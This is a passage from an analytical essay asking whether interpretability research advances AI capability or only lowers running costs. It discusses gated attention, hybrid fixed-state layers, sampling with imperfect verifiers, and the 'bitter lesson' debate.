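Large developers have since adopted the combination of a few attention layers with many fixed-state layers, though not H3 itself. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the architectures of open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has 36 fixed-state layers (Gated DeltaNet) and 12 attention layers, and the largest version of Qwen3.5 he describes has 45 and 15. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in July 2026, has 69 fixed-state layers (Kimi Delta Attention) and 24 attention layers.

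These layers draw on both linear attention and Mamba. Plain linear attention can only add new information to its state. The delta rule changes what the state already holds for a key, and a forgetting gate lets old information fade. The paper that introduced Gated DeltaNet is subtitled "Improving Mamba2 with Delta Rule", so Mamba2, the successor to Mamba, is one of its direct ancestors. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) trace Kimi Delta Attention back through Gated DeltaNet and DeltaNet to linear attention. Induction heads influenced these models at most distantly, through Mamba.

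Only the attention layers need a cache that grows with the text, so replacing three quarters of them cuts that cache by three quarters. For the 32-layer example model described earlier, the cache for 131,072 tokens would fall from 16 GiB to 4 GiB, plus a small fixed amount for the states. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, also restricts the remaining attention layers to at most 2,048 selected positions for each new token, instead of the whole text.

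It is less clear whether these layers also raise peak performance. Moonshot reported in 2025 that Kimi Linear, an earlier 48-billion-parameter model with the same kind of hybrid design, beat full attention in matched comparisons on both short and long texts. In the technical report *Kimi K3* (2026), the company claims about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its previous model and credits the gain to several changes in architecture together with better training and data. The gain would easily count as frontier-advancing if it came from the new layers. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes Kimi Delta Attention as one of several changes aimed at cheaper inference. The only exception he identifies is a new way of passing information between layers, which slightly improves performance and adds about 4% to the cost of training.

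Kimi acknowledged in its announcement that K3 trailed the strongest proprietary models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. Hybrid layers are therefore now used in very large models close to the frontier, but K3 did not raise peak capability. Research on Mamba also continues, and *Mamba-3* (2026) reports a better trade-off between performance and efficiency than earlier fixed-state models, both alone and in hybrids.

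### Gated attention

There is better evidence of a performance gain for a much smaller change. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, kept ordinary softmax attention and added a gate to its output:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(X W)

Here Y is a head's output, X is the layer's input activations, W is learned, and σ is the same sigmoid function as in Mamba. If the gate for a token is 0.05, only 5% of the head's output gets through.

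The team, most of whom work at Alibaba, compared more than 30 variants. They varied which of five positions the gate occupied, whether it had one number per head or one per element, whether heads shared it, and whether it was applied by multiplying or adding. The main comparison used a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token, trained on 400 billion tokens.

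| Change to the model | Added parameters | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.8% |
| More attention heads | 201 million | 5.953 | 58.5% |
| More experts | 400 million | 5.964 | 58.8% |
| Gate on the keys | 25 million | 6.016 | 59.2% |
| Gate on the values | 25 million | 5.820 | 59.2% |
| Gate on the output, one number per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 60.1% |
| Gate on the output, one number per element | 201 million | 5.761 | 60.8% |

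The extra parameters can't explain the improvement. Using the same 201 million parameters for more heads gave just over a quarter of the improvement, while a gate with 1.6 million parameters gave almost nine tenths. The gates added less than 2% to the running time.

Qiu and colleagues also trained ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, with and without the gate, shrinking another part of the gated ones to keep the totals equal. The gate lowered perplexity from 7.499 to 7.404 after 400 billion tokens and from 6.180 to 6.130 after 3.5 trillion. A rough estimate from the two ungated results is that the gate matched the effect of about 15% more training data in the shorter run and 10% in the longer one. These gains are slightly smaller than the 1.2-fold gains that Amodei says leading companies often find.

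The gate may help more when training is difficult. The learning rate determines how far each training step shifts the parameters, and a batch is the text processed in one step. Developers of large models want a high learning rate and large batches, because training then takes fewer steps and they can spread each step over more processors. In a trillion-token run with large batches, a 48-layer model without the gate failed to train at the highest learning rate tested. At a lower rate, it reached a perplexity of 7.363, barely better than the 7.421 of a similar model trained on 400 billion tokens in smaller batches. The gated model reached 7.101 at the lower rate and 7.078 at the higher one. It also had far fewer loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in error that can disrupt a training run.

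At long context, the gate again improved performance but not efficiency. Raschka points out that it doesn't shrink the KV cache or change attention's quadratic scaling. Models with and without the gate scored almost the same (79.8 and 79.5) on a test of long-context tasks at 32,000 tokens, the maximum length they were trained on. When Qiu and colleagues extended both models to 128,000 tokens by adjusting their position encodings, the gated model scored 58.8 at that length and the other scored 31.7.

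Gated attention therefore passes the first test, since a developer with a fixed budget gets a better model, though the measured gain at equal size is modest. It also passes the second, because reaching a given level of performance takes slightly less training. Qwen3-Next uses the most effective version, according to the NeurIPS abstract of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro and Trinity Large, which uses only attention, also have gates in their attention layers.

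Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, found that gating didn't reproduce its published effect on attention sinks in very small models, with about one million parameters. They warn against using results from these models to predict how large models behave. A developer who had tried the gate only at that size might have wrongly discarded it.

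### Whether understanding led to the gate

The gate reduced the attention sink, cutting the share of attention going to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. The largest activations, averaged over layers, fell from about 1,053 to 94. The paper by Qiu and colleagues suggests that they found the gate before they studied its effect on the sink. They had noticed that an existing design with a gate for choosing between experts still performed well with only one expert, which suggested that the gate itself was useful. They then compared variants, found the best one and looked for an explanation.

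The paper proposes two reasons for the improvement. First, a head's values normally pass through two linear steps in a row, which are equivalent to a single, more limited linear step. Putting a gate between them lets the layer compute more complicated functions. Second, most gate values are close to zero (the average is 0.116), so the gate can filter out information irrelevant to the current token.

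Experiments by Qiu and colleagues suggest that removing the sink was not the main source of the gain. When they restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, the first token still received 45.1% of the attention, but perplexity fell to 5.900, about half of the full improvement. Rescaling each head's output to a standard size, without a gate, lowered perplexity to 5.847, about two thirds of the full improvement. The sink may matter more when a model is extended to longer texts, but they say they have no rigorous explanation for that result.

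In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) had already arrived at almost the same gate by studying trained models. They wanted to remove the outlier activations that make quantization difficult. In BERT, an older language model from Google, they found that more than 97% of the outliers occurred at separator tokens, periods and commas. The attention heads involved gave almost all their attention to these tokens, whose values were close to zero, so the heads contributed almost nothing. Softmax can concentrate attention this heavily only when some of its inputs are much larger than others. Training kept increasing these differences, which produced the outliers.

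Bondarenko and colleagues therefore gave attention heads an easier way to do nothing. One method added a sigmoid gate to the output of attention, and the other changed softmax so that it could produce exact zeros. The second method reduced BERT's perplexity after 8-bit quantization from 1,294 to 4.55, and improved its perplexity before quantization from 4.49 to 4.41. The largest model they tested had 1.3 billion parameters.

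In this earlier work, understanding clearly came before the gate, but the goal was to make models cheaper to run. Qiu and colleagues call it the paper most closely related to theirs but don't say it gave them the idea. Gates had been common in neural networks for decades, and Qiu's team found the best position for theirs by trying many. Interpretability was enough to find the gate, but the record suggests that researchers could have found it another way. The decisive step for Qwen3-Next was probably a large, expensive search.

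### Positional encodings

Potts uses a different example to argue that interpretability can lead to improvements that scale. The attention formula compares queries with keys in the same way wherever the tokens are, so a transformer needs separate information about their order. Many early models added a different vector for each absolute position. A model that has learned 2,048 such vectors has none for token 2,049, and it has to learn separately that positions 5 and 6 relate to each other as positions 905 and 906 do.

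Rotary position embedding rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. If R_i is the rotation for position i, then

(R_i q) · (R_j k) = q · (R_(j−i) k)

so the comparison depends on the distance between the tokens and not on where the pair occurs. According to Potts, researchers identified the limitations of absolute encodings and found better schemes by carefully studying the transformer and the representations it learns. He says these schemes helped to make very long context windows possible, which scaling up the old encodings would not have done.

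Rotary embedding passes the first test more easily than the others. It improved small models at an equal budget in the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues described earlier. If Potts is right about context windows, it also helped the best models do something new, such as answering questions about a whole book. It doesn't reduce the compute needed to process each long text, because attention still compares every pair of tokens.

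But the link to interpretability is weak. The gap at token 2,049 is obvious from the design, so nobody has to look inside a trained model to find it. Rotary embedding follows from the mathematical requirement that the comparison depend only on relative position, and researchers confirmed its value by training models with it. Potts himself calls this "interpretability in a broad sense". It would probably not count under a definition that requires researchers to reverse engineer a trained network.

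Some designers have since dropped positional encodings. Kimi K3 has none in any layer. Rizwan and colleagues explain that the gradual fading of information in its fixed-state layers already encodes order, so Moonshot has no positional encodings to readjust when it extends the context window.

### Problems with assigning credit

When designers credit an interpretability finding, they may have gotten the idea from it, used it as a test, or used it to help explain a result they already had. Even if they sincerely say the finding inspired them, that doesn't show they would have failed without it. Bondarenko and colleagues reached nearly the same gate as the Alibaba team by a different route, so if one route had not existed, the other might still have led to the gate, though perhaps later.

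Credits may also exaggerate the influence of interpretability, because a paper is more persuasive if its design seems to follow from a principle. But engineers often absorb ideas without citing them. Orgad and colleagues cite a citation study that found that most papers citing interpretability research do not credit it with any change to training, architecture or evaluation. Although they argue that interpretability can be useful, they also say that improvements in architecture still come largely from trial and error.

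A more serious gap is that almost all this evidence comes from universities and developers of open-weight models. The leading closed developers publish little about their architectures, so outsiders can't tell whether their best models use gated attention, fixed-state layers or something better. The lack of public examples from these developers is therefore only weak evidence that interpretability hasn't improved their models. A company with its own interpretability team could use a finding to build a better model without publishing either the finding or the design.

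## How savings can be spent on higher peak capability

A method that only makes a model cheaper to run is cost-reducing by the tests set out earlier, but the model's developer can spend the savings on more computation. The developer could let the model reason for longer or attempt each question several times, have it generate more practice answers in reinforcement learning, or run more AI agents on AI research. Any of these might raise the best performance available on a fixed budget.

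How far the saving goes depends on how much of the cost is inference. If inference makes up a share g of the cost of an activity and becomes m times cheaper, the same budget pays for

1 / (1 − g + g/m)

times as much of the activity. For a finished model that answers questions, g is close to 1, so a fourfold saving buys four times as many answers. If g is only 0.2, it buys 18% more.

### More attempts at each question

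Suppose a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and someone can recognize a correct answer. A fourfold saving buys four attempts for the old price of one. All four fail with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the success rate rises from 20% to 59% for the same money. In general, n attempts that each succeed with probability p give a success rate of

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

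*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long work on deep learning theory, points out that extra attempts help most when p, the success rate of a single attempt, is neither tiny nor close to one. Four attempts raise a 1% success rate to just under 4%, while a 95% rate can rise by at most five percentage points.

The savings from shortening KV caches are smaller than fourfold. RLKV's 1.56-fold speedup, which didn't lower accuracy, would allow three attempts in slightly less time than two took before, raising the success rate in this example from 36% to 49%. Even lossy compression can raise the overall success rate. If it makes the model four times cheaper to run, the developer can make eight attempts for the original cost of two, and the overall rate will exceed 36% as long as each attempt still succeeds more than 5.4% of the time.

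All this depends on recognizing the right answer. A computer can run a program against tests or verify a formal proof, but most questions have no such check, and a developer who picks one of the four answers at random is right only 20% of the time. Choosing the most common answer, or voting, helps if the wrong answers are scattered. But if 20% of attempts give the right answer and 30% give the same wrong one, extra attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that as attempts increase, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct.

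Many real checks are useful but flawed. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that submits a random answer from among those that pass. Let t be the chance that the check accepts a correct answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is then correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and accepted, rightly or wrongly, with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). After n attempts, the success rate is

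(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the model in the example succeeds 18% of the time with one attempt and 48% with four. More attempts cannot raise this above 69%, because 31% of the answers that pass are wrong.

This problem may be worse for the leading developers. Iyengar compared 17 models on short programming tasks and found that wrong programs from better models were more likely to pass the original tests. The share that passed ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early chatbot, to 31% for GPT-4o. A developer with a very good model may need better tests before extra attempts help much.

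Attempts can also fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from making more of them. If a model always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, four attempts at each problem still solve only 20%. If it solves half the problems 40% of the time and never solves the other half, its average is also 20%, but four attempts raise that to 44%. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. Ten attempts would solve 96% of them if they were all equally hard for the model, but the measured success rates give only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a different model gives a limited gain because models tend to fail on the same problems.

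Longer reasoning can raise the success rate of a single attempt, which avoids the need to choose between answers. A smaller KV cache also helps most when reasoning is long. However, the same saving can't be used for both longer reasoning and more attempts. Four times the budget allows four attempts of the original length or one attempt about four times as long, and more attempts are the better choice only when there is a way to pick out the right one.

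### Where the gains level off

The table shows how much accuracy models gained from many attempts. Most figures come from Bay and Yearick, and the voting result for competition mathematics with Llama-3-8B comes from Iyengar.

| Model and test | Attempts per problem | One attempt | Most common answer | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, school mathematics | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
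| Llama-3-70B, school mathematics | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, competition mathematics | 10,000 | 27% | 43% | 98% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, competition mathematics | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |

With a perfect check of its answers, the small Llama-3.2-1B model would have solved almost nine in ten problems. With voting, it solved half as many, and nearly all of the improvement from voting came within the first 64 attempts.

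Results are more modest with a real check. Iyengar used a method that divides a budget between models to write programs for coding competitions, and checked the programs against each problem's public tests. A budget of 1 covers one answer from an 8-billion-parameter model. Success was 2.9% with a budget of 4, 7.1% with 16, 11.0% with 64 and 15.3% with 256, so each fourfold increase added about four percentage points. The gains hadn't leveled off, but they were far smaller than the jump from 20% to 59% in the example, mainly because most of the problems were never solved by any of the models.

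Spending the savings on checking answers more carefully sometimes helps. When the system chose among 64 answers to graduate-level science questions, making nine calls to AI judges instead of one raised its success rate by 4.8 points. On competition mathematics, the extra calls made almost no difference, because a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges.

Most of these answers came from models that are small or old by late-2026 standards. Current models would score much higher, but a flawed check limits any model, and newer systems still fail on the hardest problems. Iyengar examined the results of 175 AI systems on a widely used test of 500 real software issues and found 26 that none of them had solved.

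### More practice in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning turns extra attempts into a better model. As described earlier, the model learns nothing from a prompt if all its answers fail. If only 1% of attempts at a problem succeed, a group of 8 answers has about an 8% chance of containing a success, and a group of 32 has about a 28% chance. A developer who can generate answers at a quarter of the cost can generate 32 for the price of 8, and can therefore train on harder problems.

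The developer could also keep the groups small and train for longer. If generating answers took three quarters of the budget, cutting that cost to a quarter of what it was would pay for 2.3 times as many training steps. Scoring the answers also costs money, and this is the cost that the probes in *Features as Rewards* reduced.

Training stores any improvement in the model's parameters, so users don't have to run repeated attempts later. But it also stores the effects of a flawed check. With the one in the example above, 31% of the rewarded answers would be wrong, and training would make similar wrong answers more likely.

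An incident at OpenAI suggests that a leading developer can quickly find new uses for spare processors. In August 2026, the company restricted where researchers could run its flagship Astra models, after preliminary evidence that these might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the computation allocated to reinforcement learning with those models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. Although a security restriction freed the processors, rather than an efficiency gain, the reallocation suggests that researchers had plenty of other experiments waiting.

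### More AI labor in research

A developer can also spend a saving on AI agents that write code, run experiments and analyze the results. OpenAI published figures on this in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). As The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports, the company estimated how often agents completed the research tasks people gave them without anyone stepping in:

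| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers also changed what they delegated over this period, so some of the improvement may come from better choices of task.

In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent computation a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Heavy users spent as much as $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). If agents cost a quarter as much, the median researcher could run the same number for $600 a day or four times as many for $2,400.

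Running more agents does not necessarily get more research done. If two independent agents each had a 46% chance of completing a task, at least one would succeed 71% of the time, but someone would still have to work out which one. Interviewees at OpenAI also complained about the agents' research judgment. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference code, so they are still poor at some of the engineering that could make them cheaper to run.

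A July 2026 experiment measured how much improvement extra spending on agents buys. The agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model in a public contest where people had already made dozens of improvements. A further 1% gain costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. The best agents achieved more than people would have on budgets of up to about $3,000, but fell behind on larger ones. The researchers suggest that agents find only certain types of improvement, so running them again mostly turns up the same ones.

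In most of those runs, 70% to 90% of the money went on test runs of the training code. By the formula above, inference four times cheaper would have paid for only 8% to 29% more of the same work. Better-organized agents might spend a smaller share on test runs, since these agents probably ran more than they needed. But cheaper inference generally does little for research whose main cost is training experimental models.

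AI labor appears to have already sped up progress at a leading developer. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The 1.9 estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies, and it may not apply to research without clear answers. Readers also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

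### Whether efficiency gains increase total spending

Epoch AI argued that efficiency gains in AI were more likely to increase total spending on compute than to reduce it. In early 2025, many commentators expected developers to respond to cheaper AI by buying fewer processors, after DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the computation that comparable models had needed.

The argument turns on the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else in the economy, which measures how readily people and companies switch to AI when it gets cheaper. Call it ε. If ε is constant and the relative price of AI falls by a factor of m, spending on AI relative to spending on everything else changes by a factor of

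m^(ε − 1)

When the price of AI falls, relative spending on it rises if the elasticity ε is above 1, stays the same if ε is 1, and falls if ε is below 1. For example, a fourfold fall in price doubles relative spending when ε is 1.5 and halves it when ε is 0.5.

Epoch AI gives two reasons to expect an elasticity above one. First, better algorithms make a large training run more worthwhile (the performance effect). Second, AI can replace other things that companies pay for, above all human labor. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP, while spending on all computing hardware was only about 0.6%, so hardware spending could grow a hundredfold if AI could do everyone's work. Epoch AI also notes that investment in AI compute grew more than a thousandfold during the deep learning era, even as algorithms rapidly became more efficient.

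That record rules out the idea that efficiency always reduces spending, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase. Investors may have spent more because they expected AI to become more valuable for other reasons. In a passage that Josephson quotes, Amodei does draw a direct link, saying that companies typically respond to efficiency gains by spending more and put all the savings into training smarter models. But he was describing training, and a company can also keep savings on inference as profit or use them to serve more customers.

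Epoch AI presents much of the evidence from other markets that greater efficiency may not raise total spending. When cars use less fuel, people drive somewhat more, but not enough to cancel the saving, and most studies of energy find the same. The cost of a computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then shrank relative to the economy, perhaps because most people already had the devices they wanted. If AI stopped improving at roughly the level of a good chatbot, demand could level off in the same way, and a method that halved the computation for each answer would mostly reduce the total computation used.

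So the disagreement is largely about how much more AI will be able to do. But a saving can raise peak capability even if the elasticity is below one. If the leading company kept its inference budget the same, a fourfold saving would buy it four times as much inference, and if it halved its budget, it would still get twice as much.

### When a saving raises the frontier

A finding that makes existing capability cheaper also raises peak capability if computation limits the leading developer, the saving applies to that developer's own systems, and performance hasn't reached a ceiling.

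OpenAI describes computation as one limit on its research, and expects this limit to matter more as agents take over other work. Josephson adds that a developer needs a lot of computation to find and test ideas that help only at large scale. If research is instead limited by a shortage of good ideas, reliable checks or people to review results, a saving on inference mostly reduces spending.

Some findings that look useful on open-weight models fail the condition about the leader's own systems. A leading company may already have an architecture with a small cache, or its attention heads may not behave like Llama's. Distillation from a stronger model usually fails this condition too, since the leader has no stronger model to copy. But a published method that does work on the leader's systems is very easy for the leader to adopt.

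How far extra attempts can raise performance depends on the task. Voting stops improving after a few dozen attempts, while a search for a formal proof can keep benefiting from more because a computer can check whether each one succeeded. Cheaper inference is therefore most likely to raise peak capability in areas such as mathematics and programming, where reliable checks exist.

Even there, the savings reported so far would probably have little effect. On the coding competition problems above, a fourfold increase in budget added about four points. If RLKV's 1.56-fold speedup applied to those problems, it would add only a little over one point.

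## Which kind of spillover the bitter lesson reply addresses

The bitter lesson reply is mainly an argument about peak capability. It gives fairly good reasons to doubt that interpretability will do much to improve the best models, but poor reasons to doubt that it can make existing capability cheaper. People use the reply to make three different claims:

- The long-run version: methods built on human understanding eventually lose to general methods that use more computation.
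- The fading version: a particular insight may help at one scale, but larger models learn the same thing for themselves, so the benefit disappears.
- The track-record version: whatever the reason, no major advance in AI has come from interpretability.

The long-run version is about research strategies, so it could be true even if a few individual insights last. Anyone with enough computation could test the fading version by training models of several sizes with and without a given insight. They could check the track-record version with just a list of cases and no theory. In the 2023 exchange about *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, the researcher who gave the reply claimed that insights fade and that the record is poor, and used Sutton's essay to explain both.

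### What people who give the reply ask for

That researcher's two tests, whether a method contributes to a state-of-the-art model and whether the contribution persists with scaling, are both about the best models. A method that halved the cost of running last year's model could fail both tests, even if many people used it.

A similar exchange took place in the comments on Nate Soares's *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* (2023), a short post in which he asks people to stop pushing the frontier for its own sake. One commenter objected that interpretability and capability research are hard to separate, because good interpretability tools would work like the debugging tools graphics programmers depend on and could speed up AI progress dramatically. Someone challenged the commenter to give "one example of a substantial state-of-the-art advance" that transparency, another word for interpretability,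 had decisively influenced.

Hyena, the successor to H3, was offered as an example in response because it might allow much longer context windows. But its main attraction was that it needed less computation. When a text grows from 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, the work in Hyena's long convolutions slightly more than doubles, while the number of comparisons in ordinary attention quadruples. Nobody in the exchange pointed out that Hyena was an example of more efficient computation, when the request had been for better performance.

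The commenter who issued the challenge also suggested measuring spillover by recording a model's general capability, usually its accuracy on standard tests, along with a safety measure, such as how well a method detects trojans (hidden behaviors planted in a model). A method that improves only the safety measure would have no capability spillover. This is a sensible test for frontier-advancing results, but it can't detect lower running costs. DuoAttention barely changed Llama-3-70B's score on a knowledge test when it halved the KV cache. Judged by accuracy alone, it has no effect on capability, even though it was designed to make the model cheaper to run.

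Dan H, a machine learning researcher who comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, reasons similarly. He thinks transparency research advances safety relative to capability because it hasn't affected general capabilities so far. He would count it against a safety method if, for example, it made models better at coding.

In an older discussion, an interpretability researcher compared principled model design, in which people understand a network's parts and combine them deliberately, with the prevailing way of building models and with automated searches for new designs. The researcher thought principled design was so far behind the other two that interpretability would bring large safety benefits before it sped up capability. This argument is also about which approach produces better models. The best example the researcher could name of interpretability improving capability was an explanation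 of the checkerboard patterns in images that neural networks generate, and even that had done more to make models behave as intended than to improve scores on standard measures.

This focus on the frontier makes sense because many of these people were worried about how soon somebody would build an AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The person who first raised the case of *Hungry Hungry Hippos* asked whether it would shorten that time. Cheaper copies of existing models don't obviously shorten it. Another comment on Soares's post advises a job seeker that the dangerous part is advancing the frontier, not building products with existing models.

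A few participants mentioned efficiency. During the 2023 debate over publishing, one alignment researcher observed that each gain in understanding tends to get used up when it helps someone design a better architecture, scale up, or quantize a network better so that it runs faster. In a discussion of Mamba, a commenter doubted that interpretability had been central to the new architecture but thought that shallower interpretability work was already helping more directly, especially with inference speed. The examples included attention sinks and activation sparsity (much of a network contributes almost nothing to any given token). Another person strongly opposed publishing any algorithm that drastically lowered the computation needed for an existing level of capability. So people had considered efficiency gains, but they hadn't made them part of the standard for judging the reply.

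### Scale and understanding in the long run

Sutton's cases support the long-run version for knowledge about a subject, such as chess strategy or the human vocal tract, but it is less clear how far they support it for knowledge about neural networks. Sutton has also questioned whether language models are an example of the bitter lesson. In a 2025 interview quoted in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026), he said that they clearly use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". If it is uncertain whether language models illustrate the lesson, we can't use the lesson to settle which changes to a language model will last.

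Potts objects to the long-run version even at the frontier, because he denies that proposals from interpretability have to be highly customized. He says they can rely on "actionable characterizations of where models are succeeding and failing" instead of human priors. His example is the positional encodings discussed earlier.

Gated attention supports his denial better. It gives each head a way to reduce its own output, and training determines when the head does so and which tokens matter. The learned bias in gpt-oss similarly lets a head attend to no tokens. That softmax otherwise forces every head to put its attention somewhere is a fact about transformers rather than language. Both changes remove an obstacle to learning, which is compatible with Sutton's advice to build in only general methods.

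Potts is therefore right that interpretability doesn't have to produce the kind of proposal Sutton warns about. But this removes only one reason to expect failure. A general change can still be useless, and many findings are specific to one model. A list of the retrieval heads in Llama-3-8B, or the location of the super weight in Llama-7B, doesn't help someone design a new model.

Findings of that sort can still help someone run the model they describe. In Sutton's cases, a system built on human knowledge competes on performance with a general system that uses more computation. Engineers apply compression methods to models that scale has already produced, so these methods don't compete with scale. Llama-2 came from a huge training run, and StreamingLLM made it cheaper to run on long texts. A larger model might perform better, but someone who can't afford one or doesn't need one still saves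 money.

Sutton's view of computation even makes efficiency look more important. In the invented example used earlier, a model's score rose by 10 points with every tenfold increase in effective compute. Replace the 10 with a number b that stands for how much scale matters. A method that makes training m times as efficient then adds

b × log₁₀(m)

points to the score. A fourfold gain adds 6 points if b is 10, but only 1.2 points if b is 2. The cost of reaching any given score falls fourfold in both cases. Someone who is convinced that computation drives progress therefore has more reason than a skeptic to care about a method that makes computation go further.

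Built-in knowledge can also replace a great deal of computation. Michael Nielsen, in notes on the bitter lesson, quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on problems such as lattice field theory, a way of simulating subatomic particles on a grid. Cranmer says ordinary deep learning is almost hopeless on these problems but works when researchers build in the symmetries of the physics. Learning without them seems to take much more data and computation, perhaps exponentially more. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agrees and suggests that the bitter lesson applies more to subjects where knowledge is weak or hard to encode. These cases show that large reductions in computation are possible in principle, but they don't make such reductions likely for language models, because knowledge of how transformers work is still fairly weak.

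The best defense of the long-run version, as applied to costs, is that learned ways of cutting costs also replace hand-designed ones. Three of the methods described earlier offer some support for this, because in each case engineers left more to training. DuoAttention's learned gates chose heads better than a search based on attention scores. RLKV replaced DuoAttention's artificial passkeys with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. OpenAI let gpt-oss adapt to low precision during training, which may reduce the need to protect particular outliers by hand.

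If training finds a better way to shrink the cache than any person could, the model becomes even cheaper to run. The long-run version of the reply would then reduce the credit interpretability deserves, but not eliminate it, because people still have to decide what training should look for. The search in DuoAttention, for example, could only choose between full caches and caches with sinks and recent tokens, and its designers knew from earlier research that both sinks and retrieval heads existed.

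### Whether insights fade

H3 looks at first like a clear case of an insight that faded. It solved the artificial associative recall task almost perfectly, but Hazy Research's *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (2023) reports that H3, Hyena and similar designs were much worse than transformers at recalling information from a prompt. An attention model with 70 million parameters did better than one of these alternatives with 1.4 billion.

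The fading version predicts that ordinary models catch up as they grow, because they learn whatever the insight supplied. Here, though, the small ordinary model was already ahead at recall. The more likely problem is that success on an artificial test didn't carry over to real text, which is a reason to distrust small experiments whether or not interpretability inspired them.

Later state space models have a similar record as replacements for attention. According to *Representations of memory* (KZ, 2026), all of them have failed to show their benefits at large scale, yet recent Qwen and Kimi models mix attention with related fixed-state layers. These layers are now part of models with trillions of parameters, where one of their main uses is to shrink the cache. The idea has therefore lasted as a way to make attention more efficient, even though it failed as a better replacement.

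Gated attention is the main exception at the frontier. Its benefit was slightly smaller in the longer of two training runs, which may mean that it fades slowly with more training, but two runs are too few to establish a trend. Large developers still use it, even in models the size of Kimi K3. On the scale of the invented example, the gate's efficiency gain of roughly 10% to 15% adds about half a point, while a hundredfold increase in training compute adds 20. The gate's benefit is therefore compatible with the claim that interpretability adds little to peak capability compared with scale.

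For a saving, "persisting with scaling" has to mean something else. The earlier definition used G(C), the difference that a modification makes to performance when training uses computation C. A perfect compression method leaves performance unchanged, so G(C) is zero at every scale. The relevant quantity is

r(C) = ordinary running cost / running cost with the method

for a model trained with computation C, at the same quality. The saving persists if r(C) stays above 1 for the models that people actually run. G(C) can be zero everywhere while r(C) is 2.

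A saving persists in this sense as long as larger models keep the waste it removes. Attention sinks and massive activations haven't gone away with scale. The same percentage saving is also worth more on a bigger model. A one-third cut saves 33 cents per million tokens on a model priced at $1 per million, and $3.33 on one priced at $10.

A saving also doesn't have to last forever. Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. That help matters little to a research program that hopes to produce the best systems in 20 years, but it is useful to someone paying to run a model this year.

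The fading version has some support even on costs, because better architectures can remove waste before a compression method is applied. DuoAttention, for example, saved much less memory in a model that already had grouped-query attention. Hybrid models probably leave even less to save. In the earlier 32-layer example, the parameters and the cache for one long text each take up about 16 GiB. Shortening half the caches cuts the total from about 32 GiB to 24, or by a quarter. If fixed-state layers have already replaced three quarters of the attention layers, the cache is only 4 GiB, and shortening half of it cuts the total from about 20 GiB to 18, or by a tenth. The saving could be smaller still, because the remaining attention layers may not be able to spare the same share of their heads.

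Prices also fall quickly anyway. RLKV's speedup of 1.56 is equivalent to about 15 months of hardware progress, if the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. The price of a fixed level of performance has been falling faster, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, a 1.56-fold saving is equivalent to only two to three months of falling prices.

This is probably the best argument for extending the reply to costs, but it has two weaknesses. First, a method that cuts running costs by a third can still cut them by a third after processor prices halve. Second, the price trend already includes savings of this kind. Better algorithms account for a roughly threefold fall in price each year, which ten separate improvements of 12% would be enough to produce. Without such small improvements, prices would fall more slowly.

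### The track record

Taken literally, the track-record version is false at the frontier. Potts points out that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a new attribution method, which shows what in an image a network responds to, and used it to find a state-of-the-art classifier for ImageNet. This example meets the challenge in the comments on Soares's post. But larger and deeper networks overtook the classifier within a couple of years, so it doesn't meet the harder standard of persisting with scaling.

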